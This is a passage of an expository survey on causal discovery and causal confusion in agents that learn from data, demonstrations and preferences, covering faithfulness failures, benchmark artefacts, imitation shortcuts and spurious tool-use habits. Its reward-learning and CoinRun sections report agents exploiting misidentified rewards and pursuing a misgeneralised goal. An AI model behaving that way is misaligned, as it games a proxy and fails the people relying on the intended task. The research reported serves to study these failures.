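The theorem still allows an effect to be learned from observations when something else is known. In the kidney-stone example, the causal graph was enough to work out the effect of each treatment from hospital records. Further assumptions can also single out one graph from an equivalence class. For example, suppose B is A plus independent noise that is not Gaussian. The error in predicting B from A is then independent of A, but the error in predicting A from B is not independent of B, so the data reveal the direction. Nonlinear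 effects or noise of equal variance can also reveal directions.

Time order also helps agents, because it fixes the direction of every arrow from one time step to a later one. But it doesn't show that such an arrow is real, as the false arrow from keys to health illustrates.

### How false arrows arise

A hidden common cause makes two variables dependent, and holding other measured variables fixed does not remove the dependence. A program that assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no common causes are hidden, therefore joins the two with an arrow. Time order can make the mistake look convincing. If a hidden variable affects A after one step and B after two, A's past helps predict B, so the program draws an arrow from A to B.

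How much a hidden cause harms accuracy depends on the system as well as the method. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) tests a program that trains a neural network to forecast every variable and penalises it for using many arrows. The test used ten measured variables and one hidden hub that drove four of them. Accuracy was the probability that the program ranked a true arrow above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In a linear system, the hub lowered accuracy from 1.00 to about 0.80, and false arrows among its four effects scored 10% to 22% higher than other false arrows. In a chaotic system, accuracy stayed at 0.98 or above, perhaps because the nonlinear dynamics obscured the hub's influence.

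Some methods look for hidden common causes. One of them, FCI, also allows for selection bias, but it leaves more of the graph undecided. These methods often miss the hidden causes. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) hid 15% of the variables in each of 14 benchmark datasets and tested how well three methods identified which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. The best method, their own, had an F1 score of 0.087, and FCI had 0.064. An F1 score is 1 if a method flags exactly the right pairs and 0 if it finds none of them.

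Selection creates a false arrow between two variables that each affect which cases are recorded, just as talent and looks seemed opposed among the famous. Suppose a delivery robot archives only its completed trips, and a trip succeeds only when the battery is full or the route is short. A program learning from the archive would connect battery charge to route length, because every archived trip that began without a full battery had a short route.

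Measurement noise can add a false arrow that skips a step in a causal chain. Let X<sub>1</sub> and the noise in each step have variance 1, with X<sub>2</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> + noise and X<sub>3</sub> = X<sub>2</sub> + noise. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are uncorrelated when X<sub>2</sub> is held fixed. But if a sensor measures X<sub>2</sub> with added noise of variance 1, holding the sensor reading fixed leaves a correlation of 0.32 between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub>. A program learning from the sensor readings then keeps a direct arrow between them, and more data strengthen the apparent evidence for it.

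A poorly chosen variable can reverse an arrow. Suppose a household's records combine the electricity used by a heater and an oven into one total. The heater warms the room, and the family uses the oven when guests come. The number of guests is independent of the room temperature, but both are correlated with total electricity use. This is the pattern of a collider, so the program concludes that room temperature affects electricity use, when in fact the heater affects room temperature. An intervention on total use is also ambiguous, because raising it with the heater warms the room and raising it with the oven may not.

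Feedback within one time step causes a related problem. A heater warms a room, and a thermostat switches the heater off when the room is warm. In hourly readings, both effects can occur within the same step, but a graph without loops can show only one of them. Whether a system has loops can depend on the time scale, so there may be no single correct graph to recover.

Mechanisms can also change during data collection. Muhammad and colleagues added an arrow that was active only in the second half of a series. Their program gave it 82% to 95% of the average score of the permanent arrows, so the learned graph roughly combined the two periods. They consider this a safe error for screening, where someone checks the candidates later. It is less safe for an agent that plans with the graph, because the effect it relies on may currently be absent.

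Small samples lead to both missing and false arrows. Ten independent variables form 45 pairs, so tests with a 5% error rate will connect about two pairs by chance. A missed dependence can cause errors elsewhere in the graph, because the program uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones and to find colliders.

### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a set of equations with this property, which could describe doctors who prescribe a higher dose to sicker patients. Let S be the severity of an illness, D the dose of a drug and Y the symptoms, all measured from their averages:

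$$S = N_1, \qquad D = S + N_2, \qquad Y = 2S - D + N_3$$

The noise terms N<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>2</sub> and N<sub>3</sub> are independent and have variance 1. The drug works, since each extra unit reduces symptoms by one unit. But D equals N<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub>, and Y works out as N<sub>1</sub> − N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D, Y) = \mathrm{Var}(N_1) - \mathrm{Var}(N_2) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

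Sicker patients get more of the drug, which exactly hides its benefit, so dose and symptoms are uncorrelated. If the noise is Gaussian, they are also independent. They become dependent once severity is known, so a program that assumes faithfulness will infer that severity is a collider, caused by both dose and symptoms. It misses the arrow from dose to symptoms and reverses the arrows from severity to dose and from severity to symptoms. In the resulting model, each unit of the drug makes the illness half a unit worse, so an agent that relied on it would withhold an effective treatment.

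Near-cancellation does almost as much harm as exact cancellation. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects come from a smooth distribution, but this does not rule out near-cancellation. If doctors raised the dose by only 0.8 units for each unit of severity, dose and symptoms would have a correlation of −0.017, and a standard test at the 5% level would need about 28,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

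Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that, for any sample size, some effects come so close to cancelling that the sample can't reveal them. Such cases are not rare. Kugler and colleagues cite a proof that, in linear Gaussian models, the range of effect strengths that nearly cancel can be surprisingly large and grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows.

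The defence also assumes that nobody arranges the cancellation. Doctors who wanted to keep symptoms level would give two units of the drug for each unit of severity. Symptoms would then be uncorrelated with severity, although the illness causes them. A well-designed controller does the same, so an agent that controls its environment well can erase the correlations a program would use to learn how that environment works.

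### Why a deterministic policy hides effects

The random term N<sub>2</sub> in the dose is useful because it makes patients with the same severity receive different doses. A deterministic policy removes this variation. If an agent always sets D = S, then

$$Y = 2S - D + N_3 = S + N_3 = D + N_3$$

Once severity is known, the dose can't vary, so it gives no further information about symptoms, and an independence test will remove the arrow from dose to symptoms. Severity likewise gives no further information once the dose is known, so a test could instead remove the arrow from severity to symptoms. Faithfulness fails because neither independence follows from the shape of the graph.

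Scoring doesn't help, because every model of the form Y = bS + cD + noise fits equally well as long as b + c = 1. The true values are b = 2 and c = −1. With b = 1 and c = 0 the drug does nothing, and with b = 0 and c = 1 it causes the symptoms. No amount of data from this policy can distinguish these models, but data collected with a little randomness in the dose would.

A nearly deterministic policy can also conceal a hidden confounder. Suppose the records leave out severity, but the dose follows it almost exactly. One common check tests whether some other influence on the dose, such as the pharmacy's stock, is independent of symptoms once the dose is known. Under faithfulness, finding independence rules out a hidden common cause of dose and symptoms. But here the dose is almost a proxy for severity, so stock and symptoms look independent given the dose even though the confounding is very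 strong. Soares and colleagues use a graph of this kind to show that faithfulness can fail without any cancellation.

### The clue in the variances

In many simulations, the variables' variances accidentally reveal their causal order. Suppose A has variance 1 and causes B, with B = A + independent noise of variance 1. B then has variance 2. Variance tends to build up this way along a long chain of causes, so later variables vary more.

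Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that some leading methods owe much of their success to this pattern. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows form no loops.) These methods choose the graph with the smallest total squared error. For two variables, this is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance left in the supposed effect after prediction:

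$$A \to B: \; 1 + 1 = 2 \qquad\qquad B \to A: \; 2 + 0.5 = 2.5$$

The correct arrow has the lower total, so it is chosen. But changing only the unit in which A is measured can reverse this result. In units ten times smaller, A has a variance of 100. The totals are then 101 for the correct arrow and 2 + 50 = 52 for the false one, so the false arrow is chosen.

Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. In a real dataset on protein signalling it was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It matched the leading methods on the simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, those methods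 no longer found the right graph.

Rescaling leaves some clues to the causal direction. In the chain from X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>3</sub>, the correlation rises from 0.71 between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> to 0.82 between X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub>, because the noise added at each step is a smaller share of the total variance. Changing units does not affect correlations, so a program could still guess the direction from this pattern.

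Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, measured the effect of rescaling alongside other violations. They ran 12 methods more than 70,000 times on over 2,400 simulated datasets. For linear systems with ten variables, the table gives the average number of errors, counted as the arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. Random graphs had about 26 errors. NOTEARS is one of the methods that minimise squared error.

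| Condition | NOTEARS | PC | Sorting by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.5 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Measurement noise | 12.5 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Cancelling effects | 2.7 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Every variable rescaled to variance 1 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 30.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that methods like NOTEARS are robust to common violations other than rescaling. But only the data in the last row lack the clue in the variances, so that clue may also explain part of NOTEARS's lead in the other rows. The table does not show how well NOTEARS would perform with hidden causes in data without the clue. Rescaling does not change PC's result because PC's tests do not depend on units.

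### Time series and real records

Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) built *TCD-Arena* to test discovery from time series, which resemble an agent's records more closely. They simulated 33 assumption violations at five severity levels and ran ten methods about 30 million times. They divided the number of errors by the number of true arrows, so a perfect graph scores 0 and a graph with no arrows scores 1.

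For arrows between time steps, VarLiNGAM was the most robust method, with an average score of 0.41 over all violations (lower is better). A plain table of correlations between earlier and later values scored 0.58, slightly better than PCMCI, which relies on independence tests and scored 0.60. These averages depend on how severe Stein and colleagues made each violation, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting errors elsewhere.

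When Stein and colleagues limited VarLiNGAM to delays shorter than the true ones, its error score rose from 0.41 to 0.78, but allowing delays that were too long raised it only to 0.43. An agent that looks for causes only in the previous time step therefore takes a considerable risk, because the true delays may be longer. Combining the graphs from several methods lowered the error score to 0.36.

Simulations can't show which violations occur in practice. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) studied 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters, using data on 71 types of corporate action, such as personnel changes, and 11 items from the companies' accounts. Annotators who had not seen the data judged which actions directly affect which items, labelling 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct.

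Jonnalagedda and colleagues then measured how often each method ranked a direct effect of an action above a pair labelled "not direct" for the same action. Simple correlation over time did so 82% of the time, and the discovery methods between 53% and 70%. But ranking each item by how often the annotators had linked it to other actions could reach 86% without any company data. With that advantage removed, correlation scored 64% and the best discovery method 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

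Before running the methods, they also measured properties of the data that make discovery difficult. An action had to occur about 752 times for there to be an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty of the 71 actions occurred less often than that, and they accounted for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. A typical action also occurred in the same quarter as another action by the same company 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

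Another test used the annotators' graph to choose which variables to hold fixed. If the graph is right and no common causes are missing, direct effects should remain and the other associations should disappear. Instead, the share of correct rankings fell from 65% to 53% for items such as income and cash flow, and 64% to 83% of the detectable associations labelled "not direct" remained, depending on how the data were scaled. Hidden common causes could explain this, but so could errors in the graph, since the annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The study therefore shows that discovery was unreliable on these data, but not which assumption was most responsible.

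### Which assumptions deserve belief?

Methods that did well in simulations have not reliably done well on real data. DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, was among the most robust methods in TCD-Arena but scored only 53% on the company data, close to what guessing would score. On the 14 benchmarks that Blöbaum and colleagues used, some real and some partly simulated, the best average F1 score for finding arrows was 0.53. The method with that average came first on only three of the 14.

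Researchers disagree about how to respond. Reisach and colleagues want simulation studies to report varsortability and include their simple sorting program as a baseline. Others have designed benchmarks without the pattern. Kugler and colleagues question whether the pattern is a flaw, since some evidence suggests that variances follow the causal order in certain real data. They also point out that one way of removing the pattern moves the simulated systems closer to cancellation, so the new benchmark penalises different methods, and they suspect that no benchmark can be neutral.

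Two methods illustrate this. FLOP identifies only an equivalence class, so the comparison used a graph picked at random from that class. DirectLiNGAM can identify the exact graph when noise is not Gaussian. On random graphs with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise, FLOP did better, because the equivalence classes of such graphs are usually small and the random pick had few graphs to choose from. On chains of 50 variables, DirectLiNGAM did better. Someone who saw only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which method is better.

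Kugler and colleagues make a similar criticism of faithfulness, attributing the field's preference for it to convention. Another assumption, covariance-faithfulness, concerns correlations instead of independencies and identifies the same equivalence class. Neither assumption can be tested from the data, and each can hold when the other fails. In the drug example with non-Gaussian noise, dose and symptoms are uncorrelated but dependent, so faithfulness holds and covariance-faithfulness fails.

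Soares and colleagues propose replacing exact independence with the weaker assumption that a weak association limits how strong the causal effect can be. They estimate that limit from experiments on similar problems, such as trials of the same drug in other hospitals. These experiments provide some evidence for the assumption, but someone has to run them and judge which problems are similar enough.

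Assumptions about time order are usually safe for a learning agent because it records when things happen. Assumptions about the order of variances are much less safe, because that order can depend on whether a programmer stored the agent's health as a fraction or in points. The assumption of causal sufficiency is hardest to defend when the agent learns from people, who often act on information the agent never receives.

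## Why do agents that learn from people pick out the wrong causes?

An agent that learns from people can pick out the wrong causes even when it sees everything they see. A demonstration shows what someone did but not which part of the scene made them do it, and a preference shows which of two attempts someone liked better but not why. The agent has to infer the cause from data where many other things vary with it. Causal confusion means mistaking one of these correlates, often an effect, for a cause of the right action or of reward.

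### The brake light

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can fail with two networks that learn to drive from the same journeys. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light stays off until somebody brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

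In the causal graph, X<sup>t</sup> is the observation at time t and A<sup>t</sup> is the expert's action. Some parts of X<sup>t</sup>, such as the pedestrian, have arrows to A<sup>t</sup>, but the light does not. The previous observation and action, Z<sup>t</sup> = [X<sup>t−1</sup>, A<sup>t−1</sup>], influence everything in X<sup>t</sup>. If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago, the expert braked, which turned on the light, and the pedestrian is probably still there as a reason to brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore call Z<sup>t</sup> a confounder of the present observation and the present action. Once the network drives, its own actions replace the expert's, and the light no longer depends on the pedestrian in the same way. A robust policy would have to model P(A<sup>t</sup> | do(X<sup>t</sup>)), in which switching on the light by hand has no effect on the expert's action.

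A sign that an agent has learned the wrong cause is that extra information improves its predictions on held-out demonstrations but makes its policy worse when it acts. Developers can detect ordinary overfitting before deployment because it raises the error on held-out data, but the same check would favour the network that relies on the brake light.

De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies without the extra input came close to the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower in play.

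Those experiments added the misleading clue on purpose, so the paper also reproduces results by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game GTA V. Only one of the two policies compared received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

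The policy with history predicted better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so that row is weak evidence by itself. The results also don't establish which feature of the history the policy wrongly relied on.

### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) that the misleading feature is usually the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 60 frames of video and then accelerates for 40. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the last 99 actions correctly and is wrong only when the light changes. If the same policy controls the car, it starts by braking and never stops, a failure known as the copycat problem.

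Researchers expect an imitator to copy the expert's previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal what the expert has just done. Two consecutive frames are often enough, because they show whether the car is moving. Imitators in the lever task similarly rely on their own actions, but there the expert knew something that the imitator didn't. In driving, copying predicts the expert's next action well even when the imitator can see the traffic light.

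To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained policies to imitate experts on six simulated robots, using the two latest observations as input. They measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. On a humanoid robot, the mean squared error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some running robots never started to move.

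### Confounding or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that none of this is confounding in the strict sense, because the records include the past observations and actions, and a variable the learner can observe need not bias it. If the inputs include every cause of the expert's action, then P(a | do(x)) = P(a | x), and the best predictor ignores the brake light. Behavioural cloning would find that predictor with a flexible enough model and unlimited data from every kind of situation. They therefore blame the learner's error on limited data or a model that can't represent the expert's policy.

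In their account, feedback multiplies a policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would average Tε mistakes over T steps. But one wrong action can lead to an unfamiliar situation in which every later action is wrong too, so the total can grow as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. A policy that relies on its previous action is especially vulnerable because each mistake becomes an input to the next decision.

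The two accounts can be reconciled. Suppose a network recognises the pedestrian in 95% of the relevant frames, while the brake light predicts the driver's action 99% of the time. Relying on the light then gives the lower error, as relying on the spurious signal did in the example with two doors. The policy does rely on an effect of braking, and better recognition of pedestrians would remove the light's advantage. The disagreement still affects the choice of remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more demonstrations should help, but they agree that a truly hidden cause of the expert's actions would spoil imitation even with unlimited data.

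Recent work on robot arms gives their view some support. Many current robots use diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise step by step. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and adding history often hurts. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* and found that only older policies trained by regression copied too much. The actions of diffusion policies depended on earlier actions less than the experts' did, yet the policies still got worse with a longer history, so copying can't explain that decline.

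Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that history does less harm than earlier papers suggested. A longer history did no harm in a task that involved lifting an object, regardless of the amount of data. It lowered success in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, but by less as the data grew. One common network design failed badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. In tasks that required memory, policies that managed to move the object usually also remembered where to return it, so most failures were in handling the object. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting and note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

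Information other than history can also do harm. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π<sub>0</sub>, a widely used general-purpose robot model, to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. They trained it with and without readings of the arm's own position.

| Table height | With position readings | Without | With readings corrected for table height |
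|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm (as in training) | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| 72 cm | 0/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| 90 cm | 0/30 | 17/30 | 30/30 |

In training, the arm's absolute height always showed how far it was above the table, so the policy could rely on either, but only the distance to the table matters for grasping a pen. The last column is the strongest evidence because changing only the position readings restored every success. This shows that those readings caused the failure, which a comparison of overall scores can't show.

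### Rewards learned from preferences

People can often judge a task that they couldn't demonstrate. In preference-based reward learning, someone compares pairs of attempts, and a network called a reward model learns to assign higher totals to the preferred ones. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two attempts, the usual model of the person's choice is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

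An agent then learns by reinforcement to maximise the learned reward.

Reward confusion occurs when the true reward depends on one feature but the reward model relies on another that was correlated with it. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a set of small test tasks to study it. In one, an agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walked straight to the goal and stopped there, calm water predicts success. A reward model that relies on calm water will also reward an agent for standing still away from the goal.

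*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so human error played no part in the main results. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, by the number of comparisons in the training data.

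| Task | 780 | 7,140 | 52,326 | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the reward models ranked between 93% and 98% of new pairs correctly. The agents still failed, because the new pairs came from the same kind of attempts as the training data, whereas an agent that maximises the reward finds whatever behaviour scores highest. In Reacher, high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The reward model gave this agent an average of 45.0 and a competent agent trained on the true reward only 3.4, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the fault was in the learned reward.

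In the Feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all recorded attempts. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. Both measures shrink as the spoon nears the mouth from the front. But behind the head the signed difference is negative, so the model scored a spoon there even higher than one at the mouth.

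In Reacher, success rose sharply when Tien and colleagues removed distractor features, inputs such as joint angles and speeds that have no effect on the true reward. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the model had learned the wrong mechanism for a real cause of the reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A list of correct causes would not have prevented this error.

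More data helped most in Feeding and hardly at all in Itch Scratching. The two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward only for a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Larger reward models did not reliably fix the problem either. They steadily improved results in Feeding with the largest dataset, but in Reacher the gains reversed as the model grew further. In one comparison, a larger model was closer to the true reward on situations like those in the training data, but further from it on the situations the agent reached by maximising the learned reward.

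Real preferences also contain errors. When a simulated person gave the wrong answer in just under 3% of comparisons, the agents did much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. In another experiment, hiding the food from the reward model in the Feeding task cut the agent's success rate from 97% to 4%. The agent moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the view had enough information for doing the task but not for working out what the preferences were based on.

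### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent trained on a perfectly learned reward could still pursue the wrong goal, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show. In the game, as its designers describe it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" therefore lead to the same behaviour in every training level.

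Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than the reward it was trained on. It can do more damage than incompetence because a capable agent can pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

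The coin had some influence on the trained agents, since Langosco and colleagues found that they missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right. The difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

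Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Varying only the obstacles across thousands of levels had not helped, because the coin was always at the end.

Goals that don't involve location can also be correlated in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice was consistent with the data. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended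 to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

### Shortcuts in general-purpose robots

The largest robot datasets contain the same kind of ambiguity. Vision-language-action models, such as π<sub>0</sub>, control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers train many of them on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes from separately recorded datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), three models trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, but all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The two tasks came from different datasets, and the models had apparently relied more on the look of the scene than on the instruction.

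Xing and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to little variety within each dataset and little overlap between datasets. If one laboratory films only cups, always from the left, and another films only plates, always from the right, an agent trained on both datasets can use the camera angle to tell which object to pick up, even though neither dataset contains that correlation on its own.

They measure the correlation with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two variables are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. Let u be a feature that matters for the task, such as the object, and v one that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets that share no values of u or v, with u and v independent inside each dataset,

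$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within both datasets, in bits, and measures how varied they are. A feature with one value has an entropy of 0, and one with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2. With one object and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset an episode came from, but knowing the dataset now gives much less information about which object to pick up. If the datasets also share objects and viewpoints, the upper limit on the measure falls further, reaching 0 when they overlap completely.

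In simulations, more varied viewpoints within each dataset and smaller gaps between datasets both reduced reliance on the shortcut. But variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and tied each one to a single task, the model MiniVLA never succeeded on new combinations of viewpoint and task. They also trained π<sub>0</sub> on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a scale of shortcut reliance, where 0 means none. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the score fell to 0.

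However, the data are not the only factor. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, with a different camera angle for each task, and then swapped the angles. Here, a shortcut means the robot ignored the instruction and attempted the task that matched the camera angle.

| Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcuts, swapped pairs |
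|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA avoided the shortcut despite being much smaller than π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0.5</sub>, so larger size did not protect against it. A vision-language model's general benchmark scores also did not predict how the robot would behave. But SmolVLA had low success on swapped pairs, so an agent can avoid a shortcut and still fail at the task.

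To see where the models differ, Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In all three models examined, images pushed the planned action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this in later layers, but the correction was weak or absent in models prone to shortcuts. Training that made visual clues to the task less reliable reduced shortcuts in most of the models that had taken them.

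The strength of the clue also mattered on a physical robot. The robot had to place a cup on the left or the right as instructed, and in training the cup's colour always matched the side. When the colours were swapped, the version of SmolVLA with the older vision-language model took the shortcut in 17.5% of trials. Gerigk and colleagues then added a blue towel to the background of every demonstration for the left side. After training on these demonstrations, the same kind of model succeeded in every familiar trial and took the shortcut in every swapped one. They trained the model only once under each condition.

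## Do language-model agents learn false causes too?

The robots in the camera-angle experiments often ignored their instructions when the view matched a different task. Agents built on language models can pick up similar habits, which are tendencies to act a certain way when a cue appears, even if the agent believes nothing about the cue. These agents act by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a web search, and then read the results. They can also form false beliefs about the world, such as that a function of some website never works. A good experiment can overturn a belief, because evidence can contradict it, but may not change a habit.

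### A label that triggers a search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions using web search and Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematical ones, where code helps. They attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. In one run, each factual question began with a label that looked like an entry in a web index. The agent received a reward for a correct final answer. This reward was sound, unlike in reward confusion, but it didn't penalise needless searches.

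Yang and colleagues measured the cue's effect by asking each test question twice, once with the cue and once without. The versions were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in tool use must come from the cue. On school-level maths problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time with the web-index label and 0.9% of the time without it, a rise of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems the rise was 19.9 points. Two other cues that suggested searching raised the search rate by between 7.7 and 21.7 points. For an agent trained without any cue, the rise was never more than 1.8 points.

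Accuracy on the school-level problems was almost the same with the web-index label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), since an agent can ignore a useless search result and still calculate correctly. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed the habit.

The effect was nearly absent for Python. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the maths questions, such as the header of a Python notebook, the agent ran little additional needless code on factual questions. The largest rise was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for an agent trained without that cue. The agent had learned only one of its two tasks. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it uses that tool well.

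A control with swapped cues showed that the meaning of the cue matters too. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search. Search-like cues on the maths questions had no clear effect on the use of Python. But the evidence that competence makes an agent vulnerable is still a comparison between searching and Python, which differ in many other ways. A better test would use an agent that had mastered Python. Yang and colleagues also trained only one model, once per condition.

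The cue didn't have to be perfectly reliable. With one of the search-like cues, needless searches on the harder problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but didn't rise at 70%. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward to remove the habit. The agent lost half a point for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, meaning that a competent model could have answered the question without it. Needless searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The published results for this reward cover only maths problems, where searching is almost never useful, so a penalty that stopped the agent from searching at all would have produced equally good results.

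### How stored errors persist

Many agents have a memory, which is text stored outside the model that records past attempts and lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar records. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes three kinds of spurious pattern that can enter such a memory.

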